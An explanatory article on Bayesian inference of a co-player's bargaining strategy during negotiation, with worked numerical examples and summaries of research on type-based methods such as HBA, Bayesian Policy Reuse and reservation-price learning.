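# Bayesian inference of co-player strategies during negotiation, and why it matters for cooperative AI

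## What does it mean to infer a co-player's strategy during play?

Bayesian inference of co-player strategies is a method for working out how a stranger bargains during a negotiation. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, starts with several hypotheses about the stranger and gives each one a probability. After every offer, it revises the probabilities and uses them to choose its next move. The method combines game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, with Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence. Game theorists have studied the idea since the 1960s, and AI researchers have built it into software that negotiates since the late 1990s.

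### Games, strategies and offers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can go. A co-player is any other agent in the game, whether its aims conflict or agree with one's own. Much of the literature says "opponent" instead and calls the activity "opponent modelling". *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces this usage to early work on chess and other competitive games, where the other side is an adversary, whereas in a negotiation it is only partly one.

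Suppose two players have ten points to split. They take turns proposing a division, and the first proposal the other player accepts becomes the deal. If time runs out first, both get nothing. Both would rather have a deal than none, so their interests partly align, but each extra point for one player leaves one fewer for the other. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, and most negotiations have the same structure.

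The turn-taking procedure is called the alternating-offers protocol. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), describes it as a common choice in both theory and working software. An agent that receives an offer either accepts it or sends a counter-offer, and both sides can see the history of offers. Without time pressure, neither side has a reason to accept, and the exchange could go on for ever. The pressure can come from a deadline or from a discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 by which the value of any deal is multiplied each round. Baarslag and colleagues note that discounting has the same effect on payoffs as a probability of 1 − δ, in each round, that the other side walks away. With δ at 0.95, waiting one more round reduces the expected value of a deal as much as a 5% risk of losing it.

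A strategy is a complete rule: it gives the probability of each action after each possible history of play. "Be tough" does not qualify, since it leaves open what to do when the other side drops its demand by three points with a minute to go. Baarslag and colleagues set out a popular family of rules for making offers that depend on nothing but the clock. In its simplest form, with time t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, the rule is:

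demand at time t = lowest + (highest − lowest) × (1 − t^(1/e))

The parameter e sets how quickly a player concedes. Suppose a player opens by asking for all ten points and will go no lower than four. With e = 2, its demand has fallen to about 5.8 points halfway through the negotiation. With e = 0.2, it still asks for about 9.8 points at halfway and concedes mostly near the end. Researchers call the fast version a Conceder tactic and the slow version a Boulware tactic. A full strategy also needs a rule for accepting offers, but the formula shows how much of a player's behaviour a single parameter can determine.

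A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given co-player strategy, or against a given belief about it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the two players write down their demands simultaneously, without talking, and each gets what it asked for if the demands add up to ten or less, and nothing otherwise. The best response to a demand of seven is to demand three, and the best response to a demand of three is to demand seven, so seven and three form an equilibrium. So do five and five, and nine and one. Equilibrium analysis rules out many poor strategies, but a player can't use it alone to work out which of these divisions an unfamiliar co-player has in mind.

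### What the agent does not know

An agent that meets an unfamiliar co-player may not know what the co-player wants, how it bargains, or what it will do next. These are different kinds of uncertainty, and they are easy to confuse.

A co-player's strategy is how it bargains, which is different from its hidden values and its next action. Its hidden values are what each outcome is worth to it, including the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. These don't determine its strategy, because two sellers who would both settle for $90 may open at different prices, one at $100 and the other at $150. A strategy and the history so far give the probability of every possible next action, so an agent that knew both could make the best possible forecast. But correctly guessing the next action reveals little about the rest of the strategy, such as how the co-player would have answered a different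 offer.

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction can be about the agent's future actions, its class of behaviour (such as "defensive" or "aggressive"), or its goals and plans. An agent can use predicted actions directly in its planning, whereas a predicted class of behaviour lets it choose a ready-made strategy that it knows works well against that class.

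Below, a type is a hypothesis about the co-player's strategy and, if its values are hidden, about those values too. In the ten-point game, a type specifies only a strategy, because both players want only points.

Inferring a co-player's strategy during play also differs from learning before play. A program can train on thousands of recorded negotiations and start with a good general idea of how people bargain, but that evidence comes from other negotiations, often with other people. Inference during play uses the offers that this co-player has made in this negotiation. Baarslag and colleagues draw much the same distinction between common techniques. Bayesian learning can give a reasonable estimate without a training phase and improves it with each offer, whereas neural networks generally need a training phase and are used mainly when there is a record of past negotiations.

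*Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) describes an early system in which a software buyer and a software supplier haggled over a price between 0 and 100. Each learning agent kept a probability for every possible value of the other's limit price and updated these probabilities after each offer. Nothing carried over from one negotiation to the next, so the agents learned about each other only during play. Even so, over 500 randomly drawn pairs of limit prices, two learning agents needed 24 proposals on average to reach a deal, compared with 34 for two agents that changed their offers by a fixed percentage.

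In practice most systems mix the two kinds of learning. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) lists the usual sources of hypotheses: an expert writes them down, a program generates them from the description of the game, or machine learning extracts them from old records. Training can thus supply the candidate strategies, and the system then infers during play which one the co-player is using. The amount of evidence available during play varies widely. Baarslag and colleagues point out that two people may exchange as few as ten bids in a whole negotiation, while two programs can exchange thousands in under a minute.

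### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The inference needs three ingredients. The candidate set is the collection of types that the agent considers possible. The prior is the probability that the agent gives to each type before it has seen any move. The likelihood is the probability that a given type would have made the moves that the agent then observes. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each type after those moves:

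P(type | moves) = P(type) × P(moves | type) ÷ the sum of P(type) × P(moves | type) over all candidate types

The numerator, prior times likelihood, scores each type by how plausible it was to begin with and how well it predicted what happened. Dividing by the denominator makes the scores add up to one. When there are several moves, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the co-player's moves under that type, each given everything that happened before it. The agent's own moves affect the likelihood only as part of the history the co-player was responding to.

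In the ten-point example, suppose the agent considers three types of co-player. A Conceder gives way readily, whatever the agent does. A Hardliner sticks to its demand. A Matcher tends to concede when the agent concedes and to hold firm when the agent holds firm. Baarslag and colleagues include similar strategies in their survey, where the Matcher is called Tit for Tat. Based on experience with similar strangers, the agent assigns prior probabilities of 0.5 to the Conceder, 0.2 to the Hardliner and 0.3 to the Matcher.

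The agent now concedes a point. The co-player can either concede something in return or hold firm, which means repeating its last demand. After a concession by the agent, a Conceder holds firm with probability 0.2, a Hardliner with probability 0.9 and a Matcher with probability 0.3. Suppose the co-player holds firm. The scores are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the Conceder, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the Hardliner and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the Matcher. Dividing each score by their sum, 0.37, gives the posterior. The agent then concedes again, and the co-player holds firm again.

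| Type | Prior | Chance of a hold after a concession | Posterior after one hold | Posterior after two holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Hardliner | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Matcher | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

There are two ways to get the last column, and they agree. One is to go back to the priors and use the likelihood of both holds together, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the Conceder, 0.81 for the Hardliner and 0.09 for the Matcher. The other is to treat the posterior after the first hold as a new prior and apply the rule once more. An agent can therefore keep a running belief and need not redo the sum from the beginning after each offer. (The last column adds up to 1.01 only because of rounding.)

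A Hardliner is 4.5 times as likely as a Conceder to hold firm after a concession, so each hold multiplies the odds of Hardliner against Conceder by 4.5, from 0.4 to 1 at the start to 1.8 to 1 and then 8.1 to 1. The odds of Matcher against Conceder change much more slowly because both usually concede in this situation. Each hold multiplies those odds by only 1.5, just enough to make the Matcher more likely than the Conceder after the second hold.

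The agent can also use its belief about types to forecast the co-player's next move. Before any move, the probability that the co-player will hold firm after a concession is 0.37, the average of the three likelihoods weighted by the priors. After one hold it is 0.56, and after two it is 0.76. The forecast stays below the Hardliner's 0.9 because the agent has not ruled out the other two types.

These probabilities can still change. If the co-player had answered the second concession with one of its own, the Hardliner would have dropped back to 0.11, with the Conceder at 0.50 and the Matcher at 0.39. The Hardliner would have stayed above zero only because the one in this example concedes one time in ten. The Hardliner that Baarslag and colleagues describe never concedes, so a single concession has a likelihood of zero under that hypothesis. The type's probability would then stay at zero, however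 stubborn the co-player later became. Giving each type some chance of making untypical moves is an easy way to avoid ruling it out over one slip.

After only two observations, the prior still strongly affects the posterior. Suppose another agent had given the Hardliner a prior of only 0.02 and divided the rest between the Conceder and the Matcher in the same five-to-three ratio. After the same two holds, its posterior for the Hardliner would be 0.22, and it would consider the Matcher the most likely type. Both agents would have seen the same moves and calculated their posteriors correctly.

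The figures in the table apply only to moves that follow a concession by the agent. If the agent had held firm, a Matcher would probably have held firm too, so the co-player's move would have done little to show whether it was a Matcher or a Hardliner. The agent's own moves affect what it can learn, which is one reason why choosing a move from the posterior is harder than computing the posterior.

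### Where the idea comes from

The word "type" goes back to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Game theory at the time dealt almost entirely with players who knew the full rules of their game, including one another's payoffs. Harsanyi thought this was a serious defect, since people in real economic and military conflicts often lack such knowledge. He blamed the slow progress on games with incomplete information on an infinite regress. If two players don't know each other's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on what she believes about player 2's payoffs, what she thinks he believes about hers, what she thinks he thinks she believes about his, and so on.

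Harsanyi avoided this problem by imagining a lottery before the game that draws each player from a population of possible players of different types. In his example of two firms in a price war, a type covers a firm's costs, its financial resources and how much it knows about its rival. Each firm learns only its own type, but both know the probabilities of the draw. A single probability distribution then replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and the situation becomes a game with known rules that starts with a chance move each player sees only in part. Harsanyi's players are "Bayesian" in that they assign probabilities to whatever they do not know and then maximise their expected payoff.

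The assumption that everybody knows the true probabilities of the types was controversial from the start, according to Albrecht and colleagues, who learned this from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. It is a strong assumption to make about two strangers, and research on rational learning uses a weaker one. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), each player starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies in an infinitely repeated game and updates them by Bayes' rule. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players' predictions become accurate in the long run.

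Fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone date to work by Brown in 1951, is an older and much simpler way of learning from play. A player assumes that the other side chooses each move with the same frequency as in the past. If the other side has moved only twice in the ten-point game and held both times, a player using fictitious play would be certain of a third hold, while the Bayesian agent gives it a probability of 0.76. Fictitious play requires no prior or set of candidate strategies, but it cannot represent a Matcher, whose moves depend on what the agent has just done.

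AI researchers adopted the Bayesian method for a somewhat different purpose. Albrecht and colleagues want to design agents that can work with partners they have never met, such as robots that help elderly people or programs that trade. They define a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and outputs a probability for each action. The program can represent any behaviour, including that of a co-player that is itself learning. The space of possible behaviours is infinite, and learning one from scratch during an interaction is notoriously hard. Choosing from a small set of candidate types is much easier, and because each type is a complete hypothesis, it also gives predictions for situations that have not yet come up.

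They see little value in equilibrium as a goal. It assumes that every player is perfectly rational, which is hard to justify for a stranger and, according to experiments, false for people. It also prescribes behaviour for all the players, although the designer controls only one. When a game has several equilibria, a player can reach one and still do badly. In the simultaneous version of the ten-point game, for example, it is an equilibrium for one player to demand nine points and the other to settle for one.

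## How does an agent turn its belief about a co-player into a move?

An agent that doesn't aim for an equilibrium can choose the move with the highest expected payoff under its current belief. This takes a few lines of arithmetic when only one move is left. If more are left, the agent also has to consider how its move will affect the co-player's later moves, and what it will learn from them.

### The last offer

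Suppose time has almost run out in the ten-point game and the agent can make one last offer. If the co-player refuses, both get nothing. The agent is considering an offer of 3, 5 or 7 points, which would leave it with 7, 5 or 3. The three types accept with these probabilities:

| Points offered | Conceder | Hardliner | Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

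For each offer, the agent averages the chance of acceptance over the types, weighted by its belief, and multiplies the result by what it would keep. With the prior of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the co-player accepts an offer of 5 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.845, so the offer is worth about 4.23 points. The same calculation gives the rest of the expected payoffs:

| Belief | Offer 3 | Offer 5 | Offer 7 |
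|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 3.08 | 4.23 | 3.00 |
| After one hold | 1.85 | 3.24 | 3.00 |
| After two holds | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

Each hold adds about 0.29 to the probability that the co-player is a Hardliner, but only the second hold changes the agent's best offer, from 5 to 7.

The table also shows how much the agent would gain from knowing the co-player's type. If it learned the type before any hold, it would offer 3 to a Conceder, 7 to a Hardliner and 5 to a Matcher, and expect 5.6, 3 and 4.75 points respectively. Weighted by the prior, these average 4.83 points, which is 0.60 more than the agent expects without knowing the type. This gain, called the value of information, rises to 0.89 after one hold, when offers of 5 and 7 look almost equally good, and falls to 0.47 after two.

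### Planning more than one move

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) extends this calculation to games with many moves. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, designed it for "ad hoc" settings, where agents must deal with strangers without any prior agreement about how to behave. HBA takes its averaging over types from Harsanyi and its planning from Richard Bellman, whose 1957 equation defines the value of a move as its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation.

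The agent starts from a candidate set and a prior and updates its belief after each move, as in the three-type example. It then works out an expected long-run payoff for each of its own possible moves and plays the best one, choosing at random if there is a tie. For two players, the version in the later work by Albrecht and colleagues comes down to two equations:

E(a, h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) × Σ_b π(b | h, θ) × Q(a, b, h)

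Q(a, b, h) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max_a′ E(a′, h′)]

In the first equation, a is a move by the agent, b is a move by the co-player and h is the history so far. E(a, h) is the expected payoff of playing a after h. P(θ | h) is the posterior probability of type θ, and π(b | h, θ) is the probability that type θ plays b after h. The equation averages the payoff over the types and over the moves each type might make.

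Q(a, b, h) is the value of the agent playing a while the co-player plays b. The state s describes the situation, including the time left and the current offer, and T gives the probability that the two moves lead to the new state s′. Q combines the immediate payoff u with the value of the agent's best next move a′ after the longer history h′, which is h followed by the two moves and the new state. The discount factor, written δ earlier, is γ here.

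Each equation uses the other, so the agent works through a tree of possible futures and carries the values back to the present. The equations are written for players who move at the same time, but they also cover alternating offers if the player whose turn it isn't can only wait. When only one offer is left, nothing follows the co-player's answer, so the calculation reduces to the one in the table.

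### Why looking ahead leads to probing

Suppose the agent has a few rounds left. It can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer now, or first concede a point once or twice to see how the co-player reacts. To simplify the calculation, assume that the co-player reacts to concessions as in the earlier example, accepts no offer before the final one, and treats the final offer the same way whatever came before.

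A single concession would change the agent's belief about the co-player but not its best final offer, which would be 5 whether the co-player held firm or conceded. A second concession can change that offer. The co-player holds firm twice with probability 0.21, and in that case the agent would switch to an offer of 7 and expect 3 points instead of 2.25. This possibility raises the value of the whole plan from 4.23 to 4.38. An agent that looked only one concession ahead would miss this gain and see no reason to make the first concession.

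Time pressure can cancel the gain from probing. The best probing plan is to concede once, then concede again only if the co-player holds firm. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 2%, this plan is worth 4.27 points and still beats making the final offer immediately. At 5% a round it is worth only 4.10, so the agent makes its final offer immediately. The agent needs no separate rule for when to probe, because it compares probing with its other options and probes when that is worth more.

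For this to work, the agent must also update its belief inside the imagined futures. The equations above include this update, since P(θ | h) changes as h grows. In the original version of the equations, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy weighted the types by the agent's belief after the real history at every depth of the tree. An agent that plans this way never anticipates that its belief will change, and would value the two concessions at 4.23, the same as no concessions. Even with the updating version, Albrecht and colleagues think deliberate exploration may be worthwhile if the agent can't look far enough ahead or is still learning new types.

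Some probes do lasting damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the game lasts a known number of rounds and the agent considers two types of co-player: one always cooperates, and the other cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. The agent can't tell them apart while it cooperates. Defecting early would reveal the co-player's type, but would permanently end cooperation with the second type. With these payoffs, defecting early is better than waiting until the last round only if the co-player has a probability of more than one half of being the type that always cooperates. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed a Bayesian model for this kind of decision, in which an agent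 weighs the penalties and missed opportunities of exploring against the value of the information.

An agent that plans too few rounds ahead can choose the wrong move even when it knows the co-player's type. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *E-HBA*, describe a player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. An agent that looks three rounds ahead sees what it would lose by cooperating but none of what it would gain, so it defects, even though cooperating would bring a higher payoff in the long run.

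Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation, because each extra round multiplies the number of possible futures by the number of combinations of both sides' moves. If both players can propose any whole-number split of ten points, each has 11 possible proposals, so one exchange can go 121 ways. Three exchanges can go about 1.8 million ways, and five about 26 billion. Designers therefore have the agent look ahead a fixed number of rounds or, in larger games, sample only some of the futures.

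### HBA against people

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA on 427 visitors to a Royal Society science exhibition in 2012, of whom 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a program that learned from the frequencies of past moves. Visitors weren't told which opponent was which. HBA used a few hand-written types, such as "always cooperate" and "copy the other player's last move".

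In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA and the other program earned statistically equivalent payoffs. But in over 28% of the matches with HBA, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other program. The players' combined payoffs were significantly higher with HBA, so the gain went mainly to the visitors. Both programs looked up to ten rounds ahead, so depth of planning can't explain the difference. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute it to HBA's types, which predict how a person will react in situations that have not yet come up, where a program that counts past moves has little evidence to use.

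In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the programs looked only one round ahead, HBA won 53.7% of the time and its rival 44.0%. A modified posterior helped HBA by giving more weight to recent moves, since people changed strategy about every two and a half rounds by HBA's estimate.

Knowing a co-player's type doesn't guarantee good play either. In a simulation by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, three players collected food on a ten-by-ten grid, where some items needed several players to lift. The best human player collected food faster than a version of HBA that always knew the other players' types. They thought this was partly because people could plan much better than the program.

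### Acting on the likeliest type

Averaging over every type takes work, and it is tempting to pick the most probable type and play the best response to it. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, choice. Another shortcut, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, is to draw a type at random according to the posterior and respond to that one. These are the expected payoffs of the last offer under each method, with the agent's offer in brackets where it is fixed:

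| Belief | Average over types | Likeliest type | Randomly drawn type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 4.23 (5) | 3.08 (3) | 3.41 |
| After one hold | 3.24 (5) | 3.00 (7) | 2.75 |
| After two holds | 3.00 (7) | 3.00 (7) | 2.70 |

Under the prior, the likeliest type is the Conceder, so the MAP agent offers 3 points and ignores the even chance that it faces a type that will almost certainly refuse. After one hold, it raises its offer to 7. The averaging agent offers 5 both times, which is reasonable for two of the three types. By the second hold, the Hardliner is so probable that MAP and averaging agree. Drawing a type at random does worst after one or two holds because there is nothing left to explore on the last offer. This method has an advantage in longer interactions, where it occasionally tests the less likely types with almost no computation.

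In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) compared the three methods in a small version of poker with a six-card deck. They see two dangers in MAP. If the posterior has several peaks, the best response to any one of them may be a poor choice overall, as in the first row above. An agent that keeps playing the same response may also never see how the co-player behaves in other situations.

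In their experiments, the three methods differed less than these arguments imply. The program considered 1,000 strategies drawn from its prior. Each match lasted 200 hands, and results were averaged over 1,000 matches. Against co-players drawn from the same prior, the three methods won about the same amount. Against a player using an equilibrium strategy, one candidate dominated the posterior within 20 hands, so all three methods were then responding to nearly the same strategy. Averaging did substantially worse against a co-player that was itself learning. Southey and colleagues suggest that the posterior stayed spread over several strategies that called for very different replies, but they draw no firm conclusion, since the program assumed a co-player that never changes.

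This result doesn't count against HBA, because the poker program averaged over types but planned only to the end of the current hand. Its plans therefore left out any benefit from losing a little now to learn something for later hands. The choice of method also matters most before one type dominates the agent's belief, and a negotiation may end before that happens, perhaps after ten offers.

### Choosing among stored replies

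An agent can avoid most of the planning by preparing its replies in advance. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015), the agent has a library of policies, or complete strategies. Before deployment, it runs every policy on every type of task it knows and records how much each policy earns and what signals it produces. When it meets a new task, it picks a policy, follows it for a whole episode and observes a signal, which can be as simple as the payoff. It then updates its belief about the task's type by Bayes' rule, using its records of how likely that policy was to produce that signal on each type of task.

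An agent can use this method with unfamiliar co-players if each task is a co-player with a particular strategy. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) does this and adds a model of what the co-player believes about the agent.

In the ten-point game, the library could hold the best last offer for each type, and the agent would need only nine expected payoffs, one for each pairing of an offer with a type. But the agent is limited to the policies in its library. Without the offer of 5, the most it could expect at the prior would be 3.08 points. It also can't switch policies during an episode, so it can test a co-player with a concession and then react only if a stored policy already includes both steps.

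Rosman and colleagues chose not to plan across episodes because finding the best sequence of policies is usually intractable, so their agent needs a separate exploration rule, which HBA does not need. They compared six such rules in a simulated wildlife reserve, where a base station sent a drone to one of 68 places to look for poachers. With three of the rules, the agent settled on an answer in about 15 episodes, about a quarter of the number needed to try every place. The fastest rule favoured policies with a good chance of beating the best result currently expected. With the simplest rule, the agent 70% of the time chose the policy that looked best and otherwise picked one at random, and it had still not settled after 50 episodes.

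The agent learned quickly because a single flight changed its belief about all 68 places. A standard trial-and-error algorithm learned only about the policy it had just tried, so it was slower. Still, 15 episodes means 15 complete negotiations with the same co-player, which is realistic for a buyer and a regular supplier but of little use to someone selling a car once.

The algorithm in *E-HBA* scores each stored policy by (1 − C) × its average past payoff + C × its payoff forecast from the types, where C lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the types have predicted the co-player so far. The forecast often takes less computation than full HBA because the agent follows only the moves that the stored policy would make.

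### How much the prior matters

All of these methods start from a prior, and two agents with different priors may make different opening moves. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, found that this difference often lasts even when both agents soon identify the co-player.

The experiments used 78 games with two players and two actions each. Each player ranked the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4, and in 57 of the games the players disagreed about which was best. HBA played every game with ten different priors. Its candidate set always contained the co-player's true type and nine others that a program had generated. The co-player was either also a generated type, in matches of 100 rounds, or one of two versions of fictitious play, in matches of 10,000 rounds. Each combination ran ten times.

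HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. Its long-run average payoff still depended on the prior, and many of the payoff differences between priors were statistically significant at the 5% level. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the agent's first few moves shape how the co-player adapts, which shapes the agent's next moves, and the two can settle into a pattern that is hard to leave. An agent that looks far enough ahead can find a better pattern and steer towards it. Looking only slightly further ahead sometimes increased the prior's effect, because the agent could detect differences between types that it would otherwise have missed, and acted on them from the start.

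Some priors had consistent effects. The "utility prior" favours types against which the agent could do well. It makes each type's prior probability proportional to the tenth power of the payoff the agent could expect over the first five rounds by playing optimally against that type, so a type that offers the agent a 10% higher payoff gets about 2.6 times the probability. Compared with a uniform prior, this tended to raise the agent's own payoffs. A prior that favoured types who would themselves do well tended to raise the co-player's payoffs, the total payoff and the fairness of the outcome. A prior that concentrated on a random half of the types had no consistent effect, which suggests that narrowing the prior was not enough by itself.

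This seems odd, since the agent's hopes don't affect who the co-player is. Albrecht and colleagues compare it to optimism: the agent starts by acting as if it had met a good partner, which works well if it has, and if it hasn't, it soon finds out and adjusts. In their matches, the agent had plenty of time to adjust, and the true type was always among the candidates.

A short negotiation gives the agent less chance to correct a poor prior. If the agent in the ten-point game built a utility prior from its last-offer payoffs, it would give the Conceder a probability of 0.84 and the Hardliner less than 0.002. After two holds, it would still think the Hardliner very unlikely and would offer 5 points. If the original prior of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 were accurate, that offer would earn 2.25 points on average, while offering 7 would guarantee 3.

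## How can an agent tell what a co-player wants from how it bargains?

In the ten-point game, the agent knows that its co-player wants only points, so a refusal to concede is evidence about strategy alone. In most negotiations, the co-player also has hidden values, such as a supplier's lowest acceptable price, and the agent has to infer these from offers too. A co-player can make a firm demand because it strongly wants what it is demanding, or because it bargains hard over everything. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different combinations of values and strategy can produce the same behaviour, so the agent may not be able to tell them apart from behaviour alone.

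The two kinds of inference also depend on each other. Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent needs some estimate of the co-player's values to interpret its offers and work out its strategy. But the agent also needs some idea of the strategy to estimate the values from the offers.

### One demand, four explanations

Suppose an agent and a co-player are dividing a few objects, including a ball. The co-player values the ball either a lot or a little. It is also either honest, meaning it mostly asks for what it values, or grabbing, meaning it asks for most things whether or not it values them. The agent considers all four combinations equally likely, and then the co-player demands the ball.

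| Co-player | Prior | Chance of demanding the ball | Posterior after the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, high value | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.346 |
| Honest, low value | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.038 |
| Grabbing, high value | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.346 |
| Grabbing, low value | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.269 |

The two rows with a high value add up to a probability of 0.69. An agent that assumed the co-player was honest would compare only the first two rows and get 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If the agent would give up the ball only to someone at least 80% likely to value it highly, it would give up the ball if it assumed honesty and keep it otherwise.

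Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly. They differ in the likelihood, which for hidden values is an average over strategies:

P(moves | values) = Σ_strategy P(strategy | values) × P(moves | values, strategy)

For a co-player that values the ball little, the chance of a demand is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. The agent that assumes honesty uses 0.1 instead, because it gives the grabbing strategy zero probability. No agent can compute this likelihood without assuming something about how the co-player bargains.

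More evidence doesn't necessarily correct a bad assumption. Suppose the same choice comes up ten times and the co-player demands the ball seven times, as a grabbing co-player with a low value would on average. The agent that considers four types now assigns a probability of 0.30 to a high value. The agent that assumes honesty assigns it more than 0.999, because an honest co-player that didn't want the ball would hardly ever demand it seven times.

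The first agent can learn the truth only because a grabbing co-player in this example demands the ball less often when it places a low value on the ball. If it demanded the ball with probability 0.9 whether it valued the ball highly or not, the two grabbing types would behave identically. The probability the agent assigns to the co-player valuing the ball highly would then never exceed two-thirds, however many demands the agent saw.

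A different kind of offer could help. Suppose the agent responds to the first demand by proposing another object in exchange for the ball. Whatever its bargaining strategy, the co-player agrees with probability 0.2 if it values the ball highly and 0.8 if it doesn't. Agreement would lower the probability that it values the ball highly from 0.69 to 0.36, and refusal would raise it to 0.90. But a grabbing co-player might refuse the first swap in the hope of a better one, so this test also relies on an assumption about strategy.

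### Inferring a limit price

Zeng and Sycara's agents tried to learn a single hidden value, the co-player's reservation price, which is the worst price it would accept. In their worked example, a buyer thinks a supplier's reservation price is equally likely to be $100 or $90. The buyer also believes that suppliers in this trade usually ask for 17% more than their reservation price. The supplier asks for $117. The buyer puts the likelihood of this at 0.30 if the reservation price is $100 and at 0.05 if it is $90, so its posterior probability for $100 is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 85.7%. A buyer that always offers its average estimate would raise its offer from $95 to $98.57.

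The buyer can draw this conclusion only because it thinks it knows the markup. The asking price of $117 is also 30% more than $90. If suppliers usually added 30%, with the two likelihoods swapped, the posterior for $90 would be 85.7%. A buyer that considered both markups equally likely would assign the offer a likelihood of 0.175 under either reservation price, and would learn nothing from it.

Zeng and Sycara noted that an agent could also learn the markup, which they thought might shrink as a negotiation went on. In their experiments, however, the agents used the 17% rule throughout, and their own offers did not follow it closely. A learning supplier asked for its reservation price plus a tenth of the gap between that price and its estimate of the buyer's reservation price. If it expected the buyer to pay up to 100, a supplier with a reservation price of 40 would ask for 46, a markup of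 15%, while one with a reservation price of 10 would ask for 19, a markup of 90%.

Even so, the deals improved when both sides learned. Zeng and Sycara scored each deal by multiplying the two sides' gains and dividing by the square of the total gain. An even split scores the maximum of 0.25, and a deal that gives one side 82% of the gain scores 0.15. The average score was 0.22 when both sides learned, 0.18 when neither did and 0.15 when only the buyer did. The buyer consistently earned more when it learned alone than when the supplier learned too. Zeng and Sycara suspected that the buyer learning alone had formed a better estimate of the supplier's reservation price and taken advantage of it. These scores don't measure how accurate the estimates were, though, and an agent can win a good price with a fairly rough one.

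This became the most popular approach to estimating reservation prices, according to the survey by Baarslag and colleagues. Sim and colleagues extended it to co-players with private deadlines by assuming that the co-player concedes according to a known formula linking its deadline to its reservation price. Without further information, an agent can easily confuse the effects of the two. In the ten-point game, a player that would settle for four points and has 12 rounds left can start by asking for ten and give up half a point a round. So can a player that would settle for one and has 18 rounds left. Their demands are identical until the first player runs out of time.

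### Inferring priorities across several issues

When a negotiation covers several issues, knowing the co-player's priorities can help both sides. If an employer cares most about the start date and an applicant about the salary, each can give way on what matters less to them. Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, designed a method for finding such trades from the co-player's bids, or complete proposals. They assume that a bid's value to the co-player is a weighted sum:

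U(bid) = Σ_i w_i × e_i(x_i)

Here x_i is what the bid proposes on issue i, e_i rates that proposal from 0 to 1, and the weight w_i is the issue's importance. The weights add up to one.

The agent has to learn the weights and the ratings. It considers every possible ranking of the issues and turns each ranking into fixed weights, such as 1/3 and 2/3 for two issues or 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for three. For each issue, it considers ratings that rise steadily, fall steadily or peak in between. It can approximate more complicated ratings by mixing several of these shapes.

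To compute a likelihood, the agent also needs to know how good each bid was for the co-player, which it can't observe. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore assume that the co-player opens with its best possible bid and concedes at a steady rate, so that its bid in round t is worth u′(t) = 1 − 0.05 × t. The likelihood of a bid under a hypothesis h about the co-player's values is a bell curve centred on this prediction:

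P(bid | h) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(U(bid | h) − u′(t))² ÷ (2σ²))

A hypothesis becomes more probable if the bid's value under that hypothesis is close to the predicted value. The spread σ sets how close the two values have to be.

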